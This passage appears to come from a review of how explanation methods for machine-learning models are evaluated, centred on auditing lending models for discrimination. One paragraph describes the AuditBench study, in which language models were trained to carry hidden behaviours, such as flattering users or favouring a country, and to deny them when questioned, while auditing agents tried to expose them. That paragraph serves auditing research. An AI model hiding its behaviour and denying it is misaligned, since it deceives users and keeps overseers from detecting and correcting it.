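Participants then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

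In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, a bank could reduce the problem by asking loan officers for their own view before showing them the model.

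Despite these results, a formula can still help people find a model's faults. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing from the large weight on bathrooms where the model would fail. An auditor who studies a model in search of faults is in a similar position, but a loan officer who glances at it while deciding on an application is more like the crowd workers.

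### Simplified tasks against real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with the decision it was supposed to represent. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

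In the simulation task, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained its answers with similar meals or with lists of ingredients, and 62% said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar meals. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals' fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's answers and its explanations. In this task, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals, compared with 48% with lists of ingredients.

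So the simulation task did not reveal a large difference in how well people caught errors, and people who made real decisions preferred the explanation that led them to catch fewer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the simulation task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them. When 11 other participants had to think aloud as they decided, 8 preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, as most people had in the simulation task.

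Explanations helped overall in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with its answers and explanations. But the participants were crowd workers judging meals, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand for a simulated AI.

### Fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran an application-grounded test with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. At first they saw only each payment's details, then the model's score as well, and finally also an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter.

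The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62% to 51%, about chance level, since half the payments in the sample were fraudulent. With explanations added, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the true fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

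Their main measure was money. With the values they chose, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions is

(0.8 × value of genuine sales blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine sales)

A genuine sale counts for four times its value because a satisfied customer should later bring in another three times that value. Blocking one costs only 0.8 times its value, since half of these customers pay another way and only a tenth leave for good (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraud costs almost four times as much as blocking a genuine sale of the same value, but accuracy weights both errors equally. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud.

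| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per decision | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and model score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
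| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the second experiment, explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their accuracy or saving money, and the placebos did about as well as the real methods. Explanations did make the analysts more confident, from being sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone to 36% with LIME, so an evaluation based only on how the analysts felt would have counted the explanations as a success.

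Three analysts is a very small sample, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. But the two experiments show how much the result of even an application-grounded test can depend on its design. Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise an earlier test of SHAP, which compared how five anaesthetists performed with both the model and its explanations and how they performed with neither. That comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model.

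None of these experiments tested whether people can find discrimination, though other researchers have. A test of explanations for auditors could still use placebos and a realistic base rate, as the second fraud experiment did. If half the models in a test are biased, auditors will learn to expect bias, and their detection rate may be a poor measure of how they would perform when most models are fair.

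### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The search identified only 128 of them, or 0.7%, as having tested their explanations on people. This is probably an undercount, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" only in titles and abstracts, but they point out that even ten times as many would be only 7%. Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts.

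Surveys that examine the papers' contents find higher figures. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues in which 20% of methods had a user study. It also cites a 2021 survey that found 21% for contrastive explanations, which include counterfactual explanations.

*Position* gives the latest count, covering 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the counting, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of the 25 cases they checked. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

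*Position* also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Three-quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, but the fraud analysts' misplaced confidence is a reason not to rely on that figure.

### Evaluating the internals of neural networks

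Much recent research tries to explain neural networks by examining their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. The methods vary in how much they can prove. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), looking for the most active components takes little computation but mainly reveals correlations. To show that a component causes some behaviour, researchers usually have to change it and see what happens. This takes more computation, and the results can depend on the details of the set-up.

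*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, focuses on faithfulness and has two tracks. In the first, a method identifies a set of components, called a circuit, as responsible for a task. The testers then measure how much of the network's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes, and the score is the area under the resulting curve (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

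In the second track, a method identifies where the network represents a concept. Testers then alter the concept there and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. For example, if a method identified part of a hiring model as representing an applicant's sex, a tester could switch the value there and see whether the model's decisions changed.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular method, break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then label the features in words. *MIB* reports that on the second track these features were no better than the network's own raw dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied a modern version of the randomisation check by fixing parts of the autoencoders at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90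 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known true features, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation.

Other researchers measure whether a tool helps an investigator. This is closer to an application-grounded test, although the investigator is usually an AI agent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them when asked. An agent then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58% with its best tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools. A tool could also produce useful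 evidence without helping the agent, because the agent sometimes barely used the tool or failed to draw the right conclusion.

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected odd behaviours that language models already had and used them for a form of counterfactual simulation. For example, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI predictor had to judge from a transcript whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

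Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, didn't improve the predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in tests with planted behaviours. Their outputs usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated that the concept caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the result of an edit is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit. In the same way, an auditor can measure a flip rate by swapping the names on CVs.

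### Claims that a test could refute

Leavitt and Morcos think interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and they want more hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Their main example is neurons that respond to one feature of an image, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions is untestable, because nobody has said what would count as evidence against it. The prediction that researchers will find such neurons is testable, but finding them wouldn't show that the network needs them.

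A better hypothesis is that disabling these neurons will make the network less accurate. The strongest version predicts that accuracy will fall most on images that contain the feature, and in proportion to how selectively each neuron responds to it. It also includes the rival hypothesis that the network spreads the feature over many neurons, and predicts the different result this would produce. For example, one team found a neuron that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, but when another team disabled it, the network still distinguished the two almost as accurately.

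If a supplier tells a bank that its software "reveals discrimination", the bank needs a more specific claim to test. For example, the supplier could claim that specialists who use the software will catch 20 percentage points more of the biased loan models than specialists who see random explanations, or only each group's approval and error rates, without wrongly flagging more of the fair models.

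## What can an explanation show about discrimination, in principle?

An explanation can help someone find discrimination only if it contains some trace of that discrimination. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question, and working through a small model by hand can answer much of it.

Suppose a lender uses a linear formula that doesn't use race but subtracts one point from the score of anyone who lives in a listed postcode. A flag records whether they do, and it equals 1 for 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The two groups are the same size and otherwise alike.

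### A gap that single explanations miss

Half of all applicants live in listed postcodes, so the average flag is 0.5. SHAP multiplies the flag's weight by the applicant's flag minus that average. The result is −1 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5 for applicants in a listed postcode and −1 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.5 for everyone else. Race has a SHAP value of zero for every applicant because its weight is zero.

None of these explanations looks suspicious. Each assigns a member of group B in a listed postcode the same −0.5 as a neighbour from group A. Yet group B loses 0.8 points on average and group A only 0.2, so their mean scores differ by 0.6. If scores before the deduction are spread evenly over ten points, with the threshold in the middle, the lender approves 48% of group A and 42% of group B.

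Analysts often summarise a whole model by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP numbers, ignoring their signs. This doesn't reveal the gap either, because the flag's average size is 0.5 in both groups. The gap appears only when someone keeps the signs and averages each group separately:

group A: 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (+0.5) = +0.3

group B: 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (+0.5) = −0.3

The difference is 0.6, as it should be. But to calculate it, the analyst must know which group each applicant belongs to, and anyone who knows that can detect the gap without SHAP by comparing the two groups' mean scores.

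Another version of SHAP does give race a nonzero value. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the interventional version, used above, from an observational one. The interventional version ignores any link between features, while the observational version uses the expected score given the features known so far. If race comes first, learning that an applicant belongs to group B raises the expected deduction from 0.5 to 0.8 points. If the postcode is already known, learning the applicant's race changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives race a value of −0.15 for every member of group B and, by the same reasoning, +0.15 for every member of group A.

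Chen and colleagues saw this effect in a model that used health survey data to predict deaths. Body mass index received some of the credit even though the model didn't use it. They suggest that observational SHAP could expose a model's hidden dependence on a protected attribute, but add that a simple check for correlated features can find proxies too. Both approaches need data on the protected attribute.

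### Which input carries the gap

The explanation is more useful for tracing the gap to its source. Comparing mean scores shows that group B does worse but not why. Averaging the SHAP values by group attributes the whole 0.6 gap to the postcode flag and none of it to income or time in the job, so the lender knows which input to investigate. With a linear formula, the lender could get the same answer by multiplying each input's weight by the difference between the groups' averages for that input. A complicated model has no such weights, so SHAP might help there.

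An explanation can also uncover gaps that cancel out. Suppose members of group B have spent longer in their jobs and gain 0.6 points on average for that. The mean scores are now equal, so comparing them shows no gap, but the attributions still show −0.6 for postcode and +0.6 for time in the job. The lender would then know about the postcode penalty, which it may or may not have to remove given that an unrelated advantage offsets it.

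Several methods build on this idea. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) adapts SHAP so that the feature values add up to the difference in selection rates between two groups instead of to one applicant's score. The method in *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) tests whether a model meets a chosen fairness criterion and breaks down any disparity by feature.

However, group averages can mislead. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) criticises a proposal by Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, to compare the groups' average attributions for each feature. Equal averages are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal selection rates. For example, if everyone in group A scores 50, while half of group B scores 40 and half 60, the averages match. But a lender with a threshold of 55 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

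Such breakdowns also leave out causal relationships between features, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. If banks have closed their branches in the listed postcodes, people there may have fewer entries in their credit records. SHAP would then assign part of the gap to credit records, even though that part results from where they live.

### When an imitation blames the wrong input

Some explanations are simple models trained to imitate a black box. Suppose an outside analyst knows a lender's decisions and the applicants' race, but not their postcodes. The analyst proposes a formula that subtracts one point from every member of group B and nothing from group A.

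This formula gets the deduction wrong for one applicant in five. But a wrong deduction changes the decision only for the tenth of applicants whose scores are within a point of the threshold. The formula therefore differs from the lender's model on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of decisions, so its fidelity is 98%, even though it gives race as a reason, which the model never uses.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. An explanation that accurately imitates such a model's predictions could therefore give someone's race as the reason for a prediction, even if the model used only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial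 tool for predicting reoffending.

Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The analyst's formula is a reasonable summary, because members of group B do get lower scores, but it is wrong about the mechanism, which affects the remedy. Deleting race from the lender's data would change nothing, while removing the postcode flag would close the gap.

An explanation with high fidelity can therefore wrongly indicate direct bias, just as the one with 96% fidelity in the previous section concealed indirect bias. The problem is worst when two features always go together. If everyone in group B and nobody in group A lived in a listed postcode, no record of real decisions could show which feature the lender used. The analyst would have to submit invented applicants, such as a member of group B with an unlisted postcode.

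### Why explanation methods disagree

Even methods that work directly on the lender's formula give the postcode flag different numbers:

| Method | Listed postcode | Other postcode | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −1 | −1 | How fast the score changes as the flag rises |
| Gradient × input | −1 | 0 | That rate times the applicant's own value |
| Interventional SHAP | −0.5 | +0.5 | The applicant's position relative to the average applicant |
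| Observational SHAP, for group B | −0.35 | +0.65 | The flag's share of the credit after some has gone to race |

All four rows are correct, but their numbers for an applicant in an unlisted postcode range from −1 to +0.65. An auditor who saw only one row could conclude that the postcode hurt this applicant, helped them or had no effect.

Practitioners run into such conflicts regularly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan, one showing a past bankruptcy as a factor for the refusal and the other showing it as a factor against.

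Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on several models and datasets. They measured how many of the most important features two methods had in common, and whether the methods agreed on the order of those features and on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. For a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which has 20 features instead of seven. They also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about simpler models.

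Practitioners in an online study had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of their answers, they either described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts between explanation methods are not errors. Gradients and SHAP compute different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. The paper advises analysts to check first that two methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and then that both compare the applicant with the same reference, such as an average applicant. If a method ranks the features differently each time it runs with unchanged settings, the method itself is unstable.

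The table supports this argument, but an auditor still has to decide which quantity matters. If an audit standard doesn't specify the method and the comparison in advance, two honest auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same applicant, and a lender that wants to hide discrimination can pick the conclusion that favors it.

### The impossibility theorem

SHAP is popular partly because of its attractive mathematical properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these properties together cause a serious problem.

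The first property is completeness, meaning that the numbers for any applicant x add up as SHAP's do:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f

The second property is linearity. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a linear method gives each feature the number it would get if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

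Suppose a lender's applicants are evenly spread between the ages of 20 and 60, and its model subtracts one point for each year that an applicant is away from 40. A 50-year-old loses 10 points. Applicants also lose 10 points on average, so SHAP gives the 50-year-old's age a value of zero, even though the same applicant would score one point less at 51. A 30-year-old's age also gets zero, although that applicant would score one point more at 31. SHAP would give age a zero for every applicant if the model ignored age, so a zero for one applicant doesn't show that age didn't matter.

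Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who mistakenly concluded from SHAP values near zero that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem generalises the example. An auditor wants to know how a model's output changes as one feature varies near an applicant's actual value, and has two possible answers in mind, such as "the score falls with age" and "age makes no difference". The auditor may use any rule that turns the attributions into a verdict. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule flags a model in which the score falls with age, and specificity is the chance that it clears a model in which age makes no difference. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model of each kind on which the rule does worst. For any complete and linear method,

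specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Therefore, if a rule is guaranteed to flag a discriminatory model at least 90% of the time, its guaranteed rate of clearing a non-discriminatory model is at most 10%. An auditor could match these guarantees by ignoring the attributions and flagging nine in ten models at random.

The proof shows that a model can treat the applicant and similar people in any way and still produce any attribution. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, so changing how the model treats very different people shifts the attribution, even if the model treats the applicant and similar people as before.

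The theorem depends on two assumptions:

- The feature must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's, and some of the people in the comparison must fall outside the neighbourhood that the auditor is asking about.
- The possible models must be varied enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

To test whether the worst-case result matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, and whether changing the feature would affect the output much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, though not reliably, and no method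 did much better than chance on images.

The theorem doesn't apply to the lender's postcode flag, which has only two values, or to models known to be linear, where SHAP reveals the weights. Gradients correctly show the effect of a small enough change. For any model, completeness guarantees that the differences between two groups' average SHAP values add up to the gap in their mean scores. But in a complicated model, a feature's share of that gap may not equal how much the gap would shrink if the lender removed the feature.

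The theorem also leaves the most direct method untouched, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a test that tries n random values of the feature and flags the model if any of them changes the output by more than a set amount. The test never flags a model that ignores the feature, and it catches a model that doesn't with probability of at least

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

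where q depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect and how abruptly the model can change. If q is 0.1, 30 tries give a 96% chance. The number of tries grows quickly when an auditor has to vary many features together, but asking about one applicant's age is cheap.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other people, beyond those the decision itself rules out. SHAP is uninformative in this sense about decision trees with no depth limit, because such a tree can make an exception for each applicant. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as the number is finite. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited and the auditor knows the limit.

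Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can provide useful hints when people explore data or debug a model, but their framework counts only what an auditor can rule out with certainty. A hint may be enough for an auditor looking for something to test, but not for a regulator who wants to know how a lender treats other applicants.

### How explanations can shorten an audit

The impossibility results concern auditors who rely on explanations to reach a verdict. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies auditors who can also choose their own test cases. The lender keeps its model secret, and the auditor submits one invented applicant at a time, receiving a decision and an explanation. After each reply, the auditor rules out the models that don't fit the answers so far and uses the remaining ones to choose the next applicant. Computer scientists call this query learning.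 The auditor only has to learn whether the model uses a particular feature, so the audit can stop before the auditor has learned the whole model.

A model uses a feature in this sense if changing that feature alone can change a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test for this by submitting random pairs of applicants who differ only in the feature. The auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting a model in which changing the feature changes 1% of decisions.

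For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation can replace all the others because it reveals the relative size of every weight. Yadav and colleagues use the closest possible applicant who would get the opposite decision. In a linear model, that applicant differs from the real one on each feature in proportion to the feature's weight. Under the bank's formula, income + 2 × years in job − 5 × postcode flag, the refused applicant fell 15 points short. The closest counterfactual raises income by 0.5 (£500), adds one year in the job and lowers the postcode flag by 2.5. These changes are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −5, the same as the weights.

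No real applicant can have a postcode flag of −1.5, and a bank would be unlikely to send this explanation to a customer. It would instead tell the customer that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, without mentioning the postcode. Counterfactuals that change only a few features are easier to act on, but they can leave out information an auditor needs.

Günther and colleagues show that the closest counterfactual is informative about models of any complexity, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. But the closest counterfactual is hard to find, and practical programs search for a nearby case without any guarantee that it is the closest. If the model may be complex, the auditor learns from such a case only what the model decides for one invented person.

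Other explanations help less in the worst case. An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant and others who nearly all get the same decision, such as "income below £35,000 and less than six years in the job". An unhelpful anchor might cover only the refused applicant and weaker ones, whom the auditor would have expected the lender to refuse anyway. Yadav and colleagues therefore could not prove that anchors meaningfully reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In an experiment with more typical anchors on income data, however, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to learn a linear model.

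The difference between worst and average cases was larger for decision trees. Here the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision, and the auditor keeps altering applicants to explore other branches until the feature turns up. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the audit 1,000 times on each of several trees, including three that predicted whether people would default on credit. The auditor wanted to know whether these trees used sex:

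| Maximum depth of tree | Nodes | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings are substantial on average, but they aren't guaranteed for the next tree, which might use sex only in one remote branch. The auditor must also know what kind of model the lender uses, and the lender must answer truthfully.

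The audit's main limitation is that it only shows which inputs the model uses. For the lender with the postcode flag, it would correctly find that the model uses postcode and not race, but it would miss the gap of 0.6 points, because that gap depends on where the members of each group live.

### Can explanations certify that a model is fair?

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) claim that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They call a system procedurally fair if people who are alike in all relevant features get the same mix of explanations whatever their group. Proxies don't count as relevant features.

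The lender's model fails this standard because 80% of group B but only 20% of group A get a SHAP value of −0.5 for their postcode. Anyone with group data can see this difference. So explanations can sometimes prove that a model is unfair in this sense, and the survey's claim is only about proving that a model is fair.

To support it, Popoola and Sheppard describe a model that is fair on the cases an auditor submits and unfair on real applicants. A method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish this model from a fair one if it tests only the submitted cases. That is correct, but the problem is more with the choice of cases than with explanations. An auditor who submitted invented applicants and compared their approval rates would miss the unfairness too.

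SHAP and LIME are especially vulnerable because they query the model with altered copies of an applicant's data, which may not resemble any real person. An auditor who compares the lender's actual decisions across groups is much better protected, because the model in the proof is unfair in its decisions about real applicants.

The claim is also too strong if "certify" has its usual statistical meaning. Suppose an auditor draws 300 real applications at random, changes only the applicant's race in each, and finds that no decision changes. If the model treats the altered applications as it would treat real ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the lender's flip rate for race is below 1%. The certificate is useful, but the lender with the postcode flag would receive it, because a flip rate measures only direct bias.

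## Do people who are shown explanations notice that a model is unfair?

An explanation that contains evidence of discrimination helps only if the reader notices it. Several teams have tested this by showing biased models to ordinary people, most of them paid workers on online survey platforms. The experiments measure three different things, and a good result on one is easy to mistake for a good result on another.

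Suppose the bank's loan officers work with a model that penalises women. Researchers could measure perceived fairness by asking the officers in a questionnaire whether the model is fair. They could measure accuracy by counting how many applications the officers decide correctly. Or they could measure the actual fairness of the decisions by comparing the officers' approval or error rates for women and men.

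A loan officer who distrusts the model might approve every woman the model recommends refusing. That would narrow the gap in approval rates between women and men, but some of those women would default, so the officer's decisions might be no more accurate than before. Another officer might say in the questionnaire that the model is sexist but keep following its recommendations.

### Four styles of explanation

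In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) measured how fair people thought a model was. They trained a simple model to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, using their race, age, the seriousness of the charge and previous convictions as inputs. They trained a second version on data altered to reduce the bias, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036 and left the accuracy at about 67%.

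Each of the 160 participants saw one version of the model and one style of explanation:

- Influence explanations show how much weight the model gives each feature.
- Demographic explanations give the share of past defendants with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity explanations state which changes would reverse the prediction, for example that the model would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant had been Caucasian.
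- Case-based explanations give the share of past defendants with the same features who had the predicted outcome.

The influence and demographic styles are global, and the other two are local. Each participant judged six defendants. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and its explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly. For two of the six defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the original model's prediction.

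Participants rated the original model as less fair than the corrected one and gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Local explanations exposed these predictions better than global ones. Sensitivity explanations exposed them best, probably because they showed explicitly that race had decided the outcome.

The ratings also depended on what people already believed. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral feature to use, and they didn't rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one. An explanation can show such people that a model uses race without convincing them that it is unfair. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher ratings, especially when they saw global explanations.

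Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. It also made the problem unusually easy to find. Race alone reversed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants, so someone reading explanations in random order would have to read about 44, on average, to find one of these cases.

### A lending model with direct or indirect bias

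In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) measured all three outcomes and compared bias through gender with bias through a proxy. They used loans from Prosper, a website where ordinary people lend to each other. The records didn't include gender, so the researchers made it up, assigning it so that 60% of men but only 40% of women repaid on time. For some participants, they replaced gender with the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Models trained on these data learned to penalise women in the first case and women's colleges in the second.

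The 350 participants each saw ten applicants and predicted whether each applicant would repay on time. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, five facts about the loan and the applicant, and either the applicant's gender or university. The model approved two of the five women and three of the five men, so the women's approval rate was 0.67 times the men's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. For 206 of the participants, a bar chart also showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers calculated the bars from the model's weights, so the bars were faithful to the model.

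Up to this point, nobody had mentioned fairness to the participants. The researchers then told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants in the university version also saw a chart showing which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows the change each step produced. Asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

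| What people received | Bias through | Fairness rating (1–5) | Women approved (percentage points) | Women's approval rate ÷ men's | Accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations | Gender | −0.89* | −13* | −0.13* | +4* |
| Explanations | University | +0.11 | −7* | −0.10* | +2* |
| Disclosure of bias, without explanations | Gender | −0.29 | +6 | +0.09 | −1 |
| Disclosure of bias, without explanations | University | −0.21 | +3 | +0.04 | 0 |
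| Disclosure of bias and proxy, without explanations | University | −0.42* | +8 | +0.06 | −2* |
| Disclosure of bias, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +8* | +0.09 | −1 |
| Disclosure of bias, with explanations | University | −0.43* | +7* | +0.10* | −2* |
| Disclosure of bias and proxy, with explanations | University | −0.66* | +10* | +0.16* | −2* |
| Explanations and disclosure of bias, compared with neither | Gender | −1.01* | not reported | +0.01 | +1 |
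| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | University | −0.46* | not reported | +0.03 | +1 |

Explanations helped people notice direct bias. When the chart included a bar for gender, people rated the model almost a point lower, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. When the bar was for the university, neither measure changed significantly.

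But explanations made the decisions less fair in both versions. People who saw the charts approved fewer women, while their approval rate for men hardly changed. In the gender version, they were more likely to call the model unfair, yet more likely to follow its predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction. In the university version, some participants who saw the charts wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college. Those without charts relied on their own ideas of which universities were prestigious.

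The rise in accuracy is misleading. Because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less, people scored better when they agreed with the biased model. Measuring only accuracy would have made the explanations look like a success.

The disclosures helped most when people also had explanations. In the university version with charts, telling people about both the bias and the women's colleges raised women's approval rate by 10 points. Without charts, the same information made people rate the model as less fair and slightly reduced their accuracy, but it didn't significantly raise women's approval rate or narrow the gap with men. One participant who had been told about the bias but not the proxy thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but couldn't tell from the chart whether the prediction discriminated.

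However, people who had both explanations and disclosures decided no more fairly than people who had neither, as the last two rows of the table show. The disclosures mostly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for helping people notice indirect bias, but not for making their decisions fairer.

No group judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so part of the improvement could have come from practice or from the hint that the study was about fairness. The researchers also counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model. Many people who learned about the women's colleges acknowledged the bias and then chose "neutral" or still agreed with the model, so the figures may understate how much they doubted the model.

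Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and others on bidding for rental housing, which found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions. The effect persisted after the model and its explanations were gone.

### When the highlighted words look suspicious

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. Eight were correct, and the other six followed stereotypes by labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

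One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlighted words that LIME had picked out as important. The second group's words came from a model trained on vocabulary related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the third group's came from a model trained on words that predict gender, such as "she" and "husband". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed.

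People rated the model with gendered words at 2.54 out of 5 for fairness and the model with job-related words at 3.53. But both models made the same recommendations about the same 14 people, so comparing their outcomes on these cases would have shown no difference.

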